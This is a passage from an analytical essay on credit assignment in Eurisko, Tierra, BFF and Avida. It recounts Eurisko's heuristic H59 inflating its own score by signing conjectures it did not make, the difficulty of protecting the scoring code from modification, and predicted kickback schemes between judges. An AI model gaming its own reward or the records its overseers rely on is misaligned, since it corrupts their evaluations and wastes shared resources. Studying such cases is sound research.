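In Eurisko, heuristics breed new heuristics, without a separate procedure like Holland's genetic algorithm. Lenat describes the case of H12, a heuristic that had often succeeded. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator with a record like that, so Eurisko copied H12 and replaced an AND in the copy's conditions with an OR. The copy was rated potentially relevant much more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often.

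Eurisko deleted the copy. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. The first was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, the second was never to generalise that slot, and the third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko gave each of them only some chance of being obeyed and recorded how it performed. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

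Eurisko traced the failure to a particular edit, which is more than selection needs. But because heuristics could edit anything, they could also change the records that the program used to assign credit.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its Worth quickly climbed to 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement and at first could not see what it was doing that was so valuable. When he monitored it closely, he found that it worked like this:

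1. Another heuristic produced a conjecture that received a high Worth.
2. H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.
3. Eurisko gave H59 credit for a valuable discovery, and H59's Worth went up.

H59 received credit for conjectures to which it had contributed nothing, a clear case of inaccurate credit assignment. It also used computing time that other heuristics could have used. Undeserved credit was easier to get for H59 than for agent B in the shared-reward example. Agent B had to be active when the reward arrived, and its share reduced A's. H59 could get credit afterwards, and its Worth could rise without lowering that of any other heuristic.

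Accounts of the case describe the same trick but differ in detail. Johnson says that H59 searched for the concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their creator slots, while Miller and Drexler say that it listed itself as a creator of other heuristics.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

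Some mutant heuristics also caused trouble by doing little more than triggering themselves repeatedly. Lenat told Miller and Drexler that Eurisko consistently got into infinite loops of various kinds on long runs. It had some defence, because it recorded how long each function usually took and could detect when one ran for suspiciously long. Lenat also adjusted sets of judging heuristics by hand to limit the problem.

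Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. It was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko also made mistakes when it tried to improve its own code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp has a general equality test called EQUAL and a faster, stricter one called EQ. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to replace a function, wherever possible, with a faster one that could often stand in for it, so Eurisko began to replace EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because the heuristic gave credit for the time saved and took too little account of the cases where the two tests give different answers.

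### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 parameters, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships. The battles are tactically simple, so the fleet's design usually decides who wins. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game to Eurisko. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated to be the best.

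Eurisko then simulated about 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count. After each one, it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have predicted the winner. It tested these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. The rules that survived guided later changes to the fleet.

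The fleet that came out of this had 96 ships. Most of them were slow and heavily armoured, and carried many small weapons instead of one huge gun. Nearly all the other entrants brought about 20 large, lightly armoured ships. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

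The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated battle and the other side could not hit it round after round. In the tournament final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave this ship in front, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

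Eurisko won the 1981 national tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet it had designed mostly of very fast ships with no armour. One of its general heuristics, to choose a design that is nearly but not quite the most extreme, was still useful under the new rules. According to Johnson, the organisers told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if he won again, and he did not return.

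Lenat acknowledges that Eurisko found loopholes in the game and learned little about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. H59 exploited a similar loophole in Eurisko's own rules.

The two wins are decent evidence that Eurisko could find strong designs, though a tournament of six knockout rounds is a small test. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, so at least one other entrant had found part of the answer without Eurisko.

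It is harder to argue that the fleets evolved despite bad credit assignment. Eurisko built fleets that followed one design rule and broke rival rules, which is close to comparing results with and without an agent, the comparison that defines accurate credit. A rule had to help win simulated battles, which it could not do by adding its name to a list. The Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100 because the ships that carried it kept losing to opponents with thick armour. Credit seems to have been fairly accurate for the parts of a fleet but poor for some of the heuristics that judged other heuristics.

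### Lenat's nightly pruning

Eurisko also had regular help from Lenat. After each run of about twelve hours, usually overnight, he read through the results. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on Traveller, so at that rate he would have reviewed its results about a hundred times.

Lenat credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest, and occasionally caught faulty rules that would have wasted a lot of time before Eurisko corrected them.

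Lenat's pruning matters for Baum and Durdanovic's claim because a person who deletes bad heuristics every morning is doing part of the credit assignment. He could stop a heuristic like H59 before it took over much of the computing time. A run of the same length without his pruning would have shown how much the fleets depended on it, but he does not report one. Eurisko is therefore good evidence that self-rewarding agents appear in such a system, but much weaker evidence that complex behaviour persists despite them.

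### Chips and mathematics

Eurisko's other main success was in designing three-dimensional computer chips, which Lenat worked on with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor. Eurisko combined pieces of semiconductor and metal, worked out what the result did and compared it with functions already in the program. It quickly reinvented some standard components, including the MOSFET transistor. Gibbons decided that this level was too detailed, so they switched to designing paths along which current could flow.

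Heuristics that favoured symmetry then produced a small device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Lenat made it the basic building block of his chip designs. The chip work took about ten times as much computing as Traveller and produced about one interesting device for every 500 plausible candidates. Johnson mentions one impractical find, a memory cell that would be most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip.

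The program had some independent standards here too, such as whether a device was faster than a known one or used fewer components or less power. Eurisko did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 heuristics that Lenat thought valuable, but it had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

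Lenat's starting heuristics also contributed to what evolved. When he used Eurisko to simulate the evolution of animals, random mutation made almost no progress. Progress became rapid once heuristics guided the mutations, for example by making an animal's fur thicker and whiter at the same time. According to the LessWrong entry on Eurisko, by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox, one of the program's main limits was the need to enter many new concepts and heuristics for each domain.

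### Doubts, and the code found in 2023

Critics questioned in what sense AM had discovered anything and whether anyone could reproduce its results. Lenat had described the program in informal pseudocode, a loose outline of its steps, and the blog post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes a number of misunderstandings to this.

Lenat himself conceded that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke" given that AM was really exploring short Lisp programs. It represented each mathematical concept as a program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To generalise "set of sets", AM could replace the word "set" in the program with "list" and get a test for lists of lists. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits like this often gave a meaningful concept, but fewer of them produced anything useful as the programs grew longer.

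Lenat and Brown replied to the critics in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They attributed AM's power to its large body of heuristics, and its eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. AM's results have some independent support, since Miller and Drexler note that a similar program, Ken Haase's Cyrano, reproduced many of them.

Eurisko was harder to check because Lenat kept its source code to himself. The code came to light in November 2023, a few months after his death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for file names from Lenat's thesis and finding AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller in SAILDART, an online archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected the files while Lenat was alive.

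Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs under Medley, a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system. White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes. The archive also holds logs of early runs. In a log from 20 March, Lenat (1981) recorded Eurisko rating the task of finding examples of perfect squares at 825. The task is tagged "CreditTo H7", which apparently names the heuristic that should receive credit for it.

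It is now clear that Eurisko existed, ran, and recorded which heuristic had suggested a task. We still have only Lenat's own account of H59 and of the effect of his pruning. People watched the fleets win, but neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports designing them again with the recovered code.

### Why self-reward is stable

Miller and Drexler argue that a heuristic like H59 was to be expected. A heuristic's score determined how much processing time it got, and heuristics could assign scores at will. Any heuristic that found a way to raise its own score would therefore take time from the others. They describe this as a tragedy of the commons, with processing time as the shared resource. They also count the infinite loops as parasites, because they use up processing time and return nothing.

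They also list self-reward as Eurisko's typical evolutionarily stable strategy. H59 does not quite fit that description, because it needed other heuristics to make valuable conjectures. If every heuristic were a copy of H59, there would be no conjectures to sign. A heuristic that set its own Worth to 1,000 would not need the others. In a population of such heuristics, a newcomer that earned a Worth of 700 through useful work could not displace any of them, even though they did no useful work.

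Miller and Drexler predict that if heuristics were forbidden from rewarding themselves, kickbacks would evolve. Suppose a judging heuristic J consistently gives heuristic H a high score. H cannot raise its own Worth, but it can raise J's. J then gets more computing time, which it uses to raise H's score further.

In a small model of the effect, ten heuristics start with a Worth of 100 each and share 100 runs per round in proportion to their Worth. One heuristic, J, adds 1 to the Worth of another, H, every time J runs. In the version with kickbacks, H also adds 1 to J's Worth every time H runs. The other eight heuristics stay at 100.

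| | H's Worth | J's Worth | Their share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| After 20 rounds, no kickbacks | 284 | 100 | 32% |
| After 20 rounds, with kickbacks | 463 | 463 | 54% |

With kickbacks, H and J end up with more than half of the computing time without solving anything. Banning pairs that reward each other would not be enough either, because three or more heuristics could reward one another in a circle.

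However, kickbacks work best when a judge has few favourites. If J also favoured a second heuristic, that heuristic would gain just as much from J's extra runs without giving anything back. Miller and Drexler offer kickbacks as a prediction, and cite no case of one from Eurisko.

### What freezing the judges costs

Lenat's protected layer avoids the problem only if it contains every heuristic that can assign a score. Other heuristics can still evolve ways to exploit any scoring heuristic left outside it. But protecting them all stops a large part of the system from evolving, so its standards cannot adapt to changes the programmer did not foresee. Eurisko would then partly share the limitation of AM, whose fixed heuristics worked for sets but failed on numbers.

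Miller and Drexler would rather let the judges evolve and have heuristics pay one another in money that none of them can create. Baum later built the Hayek machine on this payment rule.

They also point out that Lenat's protected heuristics were still subject to selection. He changed them when he disliked the behaviour they encouraged, and he gave more computers to the versions of Eurisko he found promising. He was therefore selecting among whole versions of the program, using judgement that no heuristic could edit.

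## Tierra: self-copying programs with no task to solve

Lenat pruned Eurisko's heuristics to get results such as a winning fleet or a better chip. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, set no such goal for the programs in Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"). The programs copied themselves, and those that made more copies became more common without anyone scoring or rewarding them.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started with a single hand-written program. Its descendants evolved into parasites, programs that resisted parasites, programs that exploited parasites, and programs that could copy themselves only in groups. Ray deliberately gave the programs no task. He argued that selection by a programmer's criteria could never be as creative as natural selection, because programs would not be free to find their own ways of succeeding.

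### Memory, processor time and removal

Tierra's programs consist of machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray invented a simulated computer whose language tolerates random changes better. The language has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another.

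All the programs share one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. It holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and Tierra manages the population as follows:

- **The slicer** gives each processor a short turn in rotation. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could cancel or reverse this advantage by giving longer programs longer turns.
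- **The reaper** removes programs once the memory is about 80% full. It takes them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and errors move a program up, so old and faulty programs usually go first.
- **Mutation** flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error. Tierra also flips bits elsewhere in memory now and then, and sometimes executes an instruction slightly wrongly.

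A program can write only to its own block of memory and the block where it is building a copy, but it can read and execute other programs' code.

Tierra programs find code by matching patterns instead of using addresses. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve as the digits 0 and 1. A jump instruction followed by 0001 makes the processor search in both directions for the nearest opposite pattern, 1110, and continue from there. Ray usually limited the search to 200 to 400 instructions, but the search can extend beyond the program that started it.

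### How a parasite copies itself

The original program, which Ray called the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. It copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and 1110, which marks its end. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a block of memory of that length.
3. It jumps to its copy procedure, marked 1100, which copies the program one instruction at a time.
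4. It divides. The copy gets a processor of its own, and the parent starts on another copy.

Suppose a mutation changes instruction 42 from 0 to 1. The mark on the copy procedure is now 1110, the same as the mark at the end of the program. The program treats this mark as its end, so it calculates a length of 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring can still measure itself, request memory and divide, but it has no copy procedure.

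This offspring is a parasite, because it can't reproduce without an ancestor's code. At step 3 it searches for 1100, which its own code doesn't contain. If an ancestor is close enough, the search finds the ancestor's copy procedure, and the offspring's processor begins to execute it. That processor still holds the offspring's address and length, so the ancestor's code copies the offspring. The procedure then returns the processor to the offspring's own code, which divides and starts again.

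The parasite executes the host's code on its own processor time and doesn't use that code up, so it harms the host only by competing with it for space. It competes well because it copies itself faster. After its first copy, the ancestor executes 813 instructions to make each new one, or about ten per instruction copied. At that rate the parasite needs about 460, so with equal turns it makes seven copies in the time the ancestor makes four.

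Even so, parasites can't replace their hosts entirely. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copy procedure within range. Each failed search counts as an error and moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. The parasites then die off and the hosts recover. When Ray turned mutation off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey in standard ecological models.

### From resistant hosts to cheaters

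Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the same succession of types and adds measurements of their efficiency. In the table, length is the number of instructions.

| Length | Type | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | With its own copy procedure |
| 45 | Parasite | With a nearby host's copy procedure |
| 79 | Resistant host | With its own copy procedure, while nearby parasites of length 45 died out |
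| 51 | Parasite that overcame resistance | With a resistant host's copy procedure |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | With its own processor and the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social program | Only next to a similar program |
| 27 | Cheater | With processors captured as they passed between social programs |

Resistant hosts dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing. Ray tested fifteen parasites of length 51 against one resistant host, and only one of the parasites could persist. It descended directly from the original parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven new ones.

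The hyper-parasite, which differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite's processor ran the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure sent it into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning it to the parasite. That loop measured the hyper-parasite again after every copy, which replaced the parasite's address and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996) compares this to a program running in parallel on stolen processors.

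Most of the remaining programs were now close relatives, and Ray considers these the conditions under which social behaviour evolves. When a social program of length 61 needed to measure itself again, it jumped to the nearest copy of a pattern found at the end of such programs. That copy had to be in the neighbour just before it in memory, so that the processor would run off the end of the neighbour and back into the beginning of the original program. Without a similar neighbour, the program could not copy itself.

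This arrangement seems to have evolved because it saved space. Social programs had shortened their patterns from four digits to three, which left only eight possible patterns. Using the neighbour's patterns helped them work with so few.

The cheater, only 27 instructions long, sat between two social programs and intercepted the processor as it passed. It loaded its own address and length, then made the processor skip the step where the social program would have corrected those values. The social program's processor then copied the cheater.

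The whole arms race took about a billion instructions, which is about three and a half days at the speed Ray gives for his laptop.

### How exploitation created new opportunities

At the start of a run, a program could do better only by copying itself faster or making fewer errors. After the first parasites appeared, hosts could also gain by resisting them. Once resistance was common, a parasite could gain by overcoming it, and a host could gain by capturing the parasites' processors. Ray argues that these adaptations can lead to further ones, because each program has to adapt to others that are also evolving.

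The cheater, for example, had nothing to exploit until social programs evolved. It catches processors as they pass from one program to another, which doesn't happen in a soup of ancestors.

These programs meet the modest standard for complex behaviour because their copying depends on several interacting parts and often on several programs. But the code mostly got shorter, and the complexity was in how the programs affected one another.

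Exploitation explains much of Tierra's variety, but some of its cleverest code came from competition for speed and doesn't obviously depend on exploitation. The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps to copy one instruction, check whether it has finished and jump back. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program of length 36 that copied three instructions before checking, which took 18 steps instead of the ancestor's 30. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

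### Whether credit means anything without a task

Baum and Durdanovic's claim is hard to apply to Tierra, because accurate credit depends on the outside payment $V(S)$, and Tierra's programs earn none.

One view is that copying is the only credit there is, and that Tierra assigns it perfectly. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, measures a program's fitness by the number of offspring it leaves in its lifetime. Let $t_a$ be the processor time that a program gets in each round and $t_g$ the time it needs to make one copy. It then makes $\varepsilon = t_a/t_g$ copies per round. In a full memory, each new program pushes out an old one, so the average program leaves exactly one offspring. If errors don't affect the order of removal, a program's expected number of offspring is

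$$d = \frac{\varepsilon}{\langle \varepsilon \rangle}$$

where the brackets mean the average over all programs.

Suppose half the programs are ancestors, half are parasites of length 45, and every parasite finds a host. With equal turns, each parasite leaves 1.27 offspring on average and each ancestor leaves 0.73. Without the parasites, each ancestor would leave 1, so the parasites gain exactly what the ancestors lose. If $V(S)$ were the average number of offspring, it would be 1 whichever programs were present, and no program could raise or lower it. On this view, a parasite that leaves more copies is fitter, and it makes no sense to call those copies undeserved.

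The opposing view starts from how a parasite is copied. The parasite supplies the processor and the host supplies the copy procedure, but only the parasite gets an offspring. The hosts would still copy themselves without the parasites, which would stop copying if the hosts disappeared.

Tierra's rules also protect property only partly, since they stop a program from overwriting another program's code but not from executing it. The hyper-parasite is a clearer case of taking without consent, because once it captures a parasite's processor, that processor can no longer copy the parasite. The program with the unrolled loop doubled its share of processor time, which the slicer was supposed to distribute fairly evenly. This resembles H59's manipulation of Eurisko's scores.

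These are good reasons to say that Tierra's programs exploited one another, but weaker reasons to say that credit was inaccurate, because that depends on what the population is supposed to achieve, which Tierra does not specify. In one of Ray's experiments, hosts of 20 different lengths competed with mutation turned off, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. The parasite improved the system if the goal is variety, but made it worse if the goal is a population in which every program can copy itself unaided.

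Tierra supports the claim about complex behaviour better than the claim about credit assignment. Apart from selection for copying, it had no credit assignment that could be inaccurate. That selection also depended partly on Ray's choices. He gave programs equal turns, which favoured short ones, and he studied the ecology in detail only under this condition.

Ray knew his programs did "no useful work". He proposed inserting pieces of ordinary software into them and giving each program processor time according to how well that software ran. Avida, the next system, rewards its programs for computing. Ray also quotes a warning from the theorist Peter Cariani that devices that set their own standards might not serve our purposes.

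### How long the novelty lasted

When Ray selected for short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum length and stayed there, even if the run continued much longer. The shortest program had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor steps, whereas the ancestor needed 839 for its first copy. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, evidently because they had reached designs that no small change could improve, although a better design existed.

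In runs that didn't favour any length, programs stayed close to the ancestor's length for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions executed. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. After that, quiet periods dominated by one or two lengths alternated with chaotic ones in which programs often failed to produce offspring of their own length. The longest of these runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions.

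Two communities died out after their dominant programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray thinks their code may have "melted", because longer programs had more mutations per copy and he had not lowered the mutation rate. This may be the clearest harm in Tierra, since all copying stopped, but Ray doesn't attribute it to parasites.

Programs of new lengths kept appearing. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. But a program of a new length doesn't necessarily behave in a new way. Ray also didn't follow the fifteen-billion-instruction run closely enough to say when its unrolled loop evolved. *Evolution of Complexity*, an essay on a later version of Tierra that ran across a network, calls evolution in the original version rich but still treats an explosion of complexity as a goal for research.

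### Programs with several processors

Life on Earth became much more varied when large multicellular animals appeared. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, tried to produce something similar by letting one program use several processors, which they treated as its cells. A new instruction, *split*, added a processor. They wrote an ancestor that used two processors, each copying half of the program, and hoped that evolution would add more.

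At first, programs got faster only by improving what each processor did. The original language made it awkward to tell the processors apart and give them different parts of the program to copy. Thearling and Ray added instructions that made this easier, and after about 215 million clock cycles programs with four processors took over.

These programs had 52 instructions, compared with 44 in the ones they replaced. Fifteen of the 52 did nothing except make the length a multiple of four, so that each of the four processors could copy 13. In the shorter programs, each of the two processors had to copy 22. The longer programs reproduced about 30% faster. Evolution then removed some of the useless instructions, four at a time, until the length was 40.

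*Evolving Parallel Computation* (Thearling and Ray, 1997) reports more than sixty such experiments. Programs commonly went on to use 8 processors and then 16. Some reached 32, even where the simulator allowed up to 256. A few populations drifted back and forth between 16 and 32 because the two were about equally fast.

One program of 60 instructions divided its copying among 16 processors, although 60 isn't a multiple of 16. Each processor copied four instructions, and four of the 60 were copied twice. Copying these twice kept the program from writing past the end of the offspring, which would usually have caused an error.

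The processors never took on different tasks. Each could have run different code, but copying a block of memory didn't require it. Later experiments on the networked version included programs whose processors performed different tasks.

This form of cooperation avoids the problem of assigning credit between agents. All the processors in a program work on the same copy, and selection keeps or discards the program as a whole. A processor leaves no offspring of its own, so it can't outbreed its partners by doing less work. The social programs of length 61 were separate agents, so a cheater could profit from them. Parasites still appeared in the new experiments, but they exploited whole programs.

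### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor program by hand, so the system couldn't show how copying might begin. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts Tierra with work in which nobody designs the first replicator, such as John Koza's study, which found self-copying Lisp programs by random search and then evolved them further.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled several simulated computers with random programs that could modify themselves and one another. The programs had no set goal, but self-copying ones still tended to appear, with or without random mutation, and more complex dynamics followed.

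One of their systems, BFF, holds 64-byte strings. It repeatedly picks two at random, joins them, runs the result as a single program and separates them again. The program can read and write its own string, so each half can change the other. A string that reliably copies itself over its partner is a replicator.

It was tempting to conclude that these interactions are an especially good way to discover replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, from the same team at Google, tested this with a program that detects replicators directly. Earlier work had noticed them only once they had taken over. The team compared BFF with simply generating random strings:

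| Method | Average number of programs tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, using the bytes that BFF tends to write | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, about half the bytes working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Adding the byte 64 helps by making it easier for a program to start reading at the beginning of one string and writing at the beginning of the other.

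Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating existing strings slowly, because a fresh random string changes far more bytes than one interaction in BFF does. Each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing. The best mix of bytes still produced a replicator after about 1.9 million programs, but with all bytes equally likely, it took 950 million. Random mutation therefore beats interaction only if someone chooses the mix of bytes well.

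Once a replicator appears, it can spread only if strings interact, because strings that mutate separately can't copy themselves over others. In another test, the team cancelled interactions that combined code in new ways beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, but the limit stopped them from taking over the soup.

The result is a reason not to attribute everything that appears in such systems to interaction. This caution applies less to Tierra's parasites, because the detector runs each candidate next to random bytes and so would reject any program that needs a host. Ray's 45-instruction parasite would fail such a test because it can copy itself only near a suitable host.

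## Avida: programs rewarded for computing

Tierra set no task, so it was hard to tell which of its programs succeeded on merit. In 1992 Chris Adami of the California Institute of Technology began rewarding Tierra programs with extra processor time for doing arithmetic. His work led to Avida, where programs still copy themselves but make more copies if they also compute certain things correctly.

### Paying for sums in Tierra

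Adami wanted the programs to evolve the ability to add two integers. He gave each program numbers to read and adjusted its processor time in each round. A program lost 50 instructions' worth of time if it had no code for reading two numbers and writing one. It gained 40 for writing a number it had read and 100 for writing the sum of two.

In one typical run, programs that echoed their input took over after 340 million instructions, and programs that could also add took over after 453 million. Adami often saw a program first evolve to echo twice, which earned it a reward of 80, and then a mutation turn one of the echoing pieces of code into an adding one. The smaller reward had preserved code that was already close to adding. Later programs combined several such pieces to collect the rewards up to three times, the most the rules allowed.

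Ofria, Bryson and Wilke write in *Avida* that Tierra had many limitations as a research tool. Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami in the summer of 1993 to write a replacement. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes Avida as the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

### How merit works

Each Avida program occupies one cell in a world with a fixed number of cells, and has its own memory and simulated processor. Most experiments prevent programs from reading or writing each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise. When a program divides, its offspring usually takes over a nearby cell and kills any program already there.

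Each program has a merit, a number that sets the speed of its processor. A program with twice its neighbour's merit executes twice as many instructions in the same time. If both need the same number of instructions to copy themselves, the faster program produces two offspring for every one of its neighbour's. Programs raise their merit by reading numbers, performing a logic operation on them and writing out the correct result. Avida checks only the result, so a program can compute it in any way.

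Merit changes only when a program divides, and both parent and offspring then run at the new speed. Ofria and Wilke explain in an earlier guide to the software that if rewards were immediate, mutants that computed but never divided could take all the processor time and stop the population from reproducing. One small drawback of the delay is that an offspring that has lost its parent's ability to do a computation still runs at the parent's speed until it first divides.

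### Nine logic operations

Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, used Avida to study how complicated features evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded programs for performing nine logic operations on pairs of 32-bit strings. The table shows each operation on four bits, with A = 1100 and B = 1010. NAND is the only logic operation in Avida's language of 26 instructions, so programs have to build the others from it.

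| Operation | Result | Fewest NANDs needed | Multiplies merit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT A | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| A NAND B | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| A AND B | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| A OR (NOT B) | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| A OR B | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| A AND (NOT B) | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| A NOR B | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| A XOR B | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| A EQU B | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match. It is the hardest of the nine operations, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. A program gets each reward only once in its life, but different rewards multiply, so performing all nine operations multiplies its merit by more than 33 million.

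Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the operations. Fifteen of its instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give it even the simplest operation. The team ran populations under three kinds of reward:

| Operations that earned merit | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
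|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

All 50 populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU, even though they tried about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million where all nine operations were rewarded. This doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without rewards for simpler operations, since a true success rate of up to about 6% could plausibly produce 50 failures, but those rewards clearly made a large difference. No particular one was essential, because EQU still evolved in at least one population whichever one or two the team removed.

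Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair answer for biology, but the experimenters still did some of the credit assignment in advance by rewarding simple operations long before any program could perform EQU.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a system where programs also had to evolve the ability to copy themselves. They filled 32 separate grids with random 32-byte programs and gave each grid its own polynomial to evaluate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to interact with another program, but it spread only if its own code copied it over its partner. Populations working alone on one hard polynomial consistently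 failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Populations solved hard polynomials reliably only when 5% of interactions could involve a partner from any grid, which let code from grids with easier polynomials reach those with harder ones.

### Harmful steps on the way to EQU

Avida can record every ancestor of a program. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the line of descent from the original program to the first one to perform EQU included 111 births at which the offspring differed from its parent. The offspring was fitter than its parent in 45 of these births, equally fit in 48 and less fit in 18.

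Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps each reduced fitness by less than 3%. They may have spread because helpful mutations soon followed in the same programs. But step 110 destroyed the NAND operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that version of the code, and one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU.

To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the team reversed it in the new program. EQU stopped working, so the mutation was necessary. If we count only the rewards, step 110 halved the program's merit. Step 111 multiplied it by 32 for EQU and divided it by 4 because the program lost AND. Together, the two steps left merit four times as high as before. A system that deleted every harmful change as soon as it appeared would have blocked this route.

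Such cases seem to be uncommon. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

### Testing which instructions mattered

Selection for EQU did not require identifying the instructions that produced it. Lenski and colleagues identified them afterwards with a knockout test. They took the first program to perform EQU in the closely studied population and replaced its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU.

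Like the definition of accurate credit, the test compares results with and without one part, but it does so inside a single program. It also helps to explain why populations failed to evolve EQU when only EQU was rewarded. Of the 35 instructions EQU needed, 22 were also needed for simpler operations, so rewards for those operations had helped to preserve much of the code that EQU later used.

Knockouts can miss shared responsibility. One program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the team's shortest handwritten version, but it turned out to contain some redundant code. If either of two pieces of code can do a job, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. When all 35 instructions are essential, each appears responsible for the whole result. Knockouts therefore show which instructions a program can't do without, but they don't measure how much each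 one contributes to the reward.

It also doesn't show which past events made EQU likely. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes a way to find such events. An experimenter saves the population at several points, restarts evolution many times from each one with different random numbers, and counts how often the outcome appears. If 10% of the replays from generation 300 succeeded and 60% of those from generation 301 did, something important probably happened in between. Replays provide the kind of evidence that Zhang's proof shows is needed, because they restore an earlier situation and run it again.

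Replays take a lot of computing, so Ferguson and Lalejini suggest starting with widely spaced points, then replaying from more points wherever the success rate jumps. In their example, which used a different kind of evolving program, the chance of eventual success could rise without any increase in fitness, a change that selection on current scores does not credit.

### How selection sorts instructions it never scores

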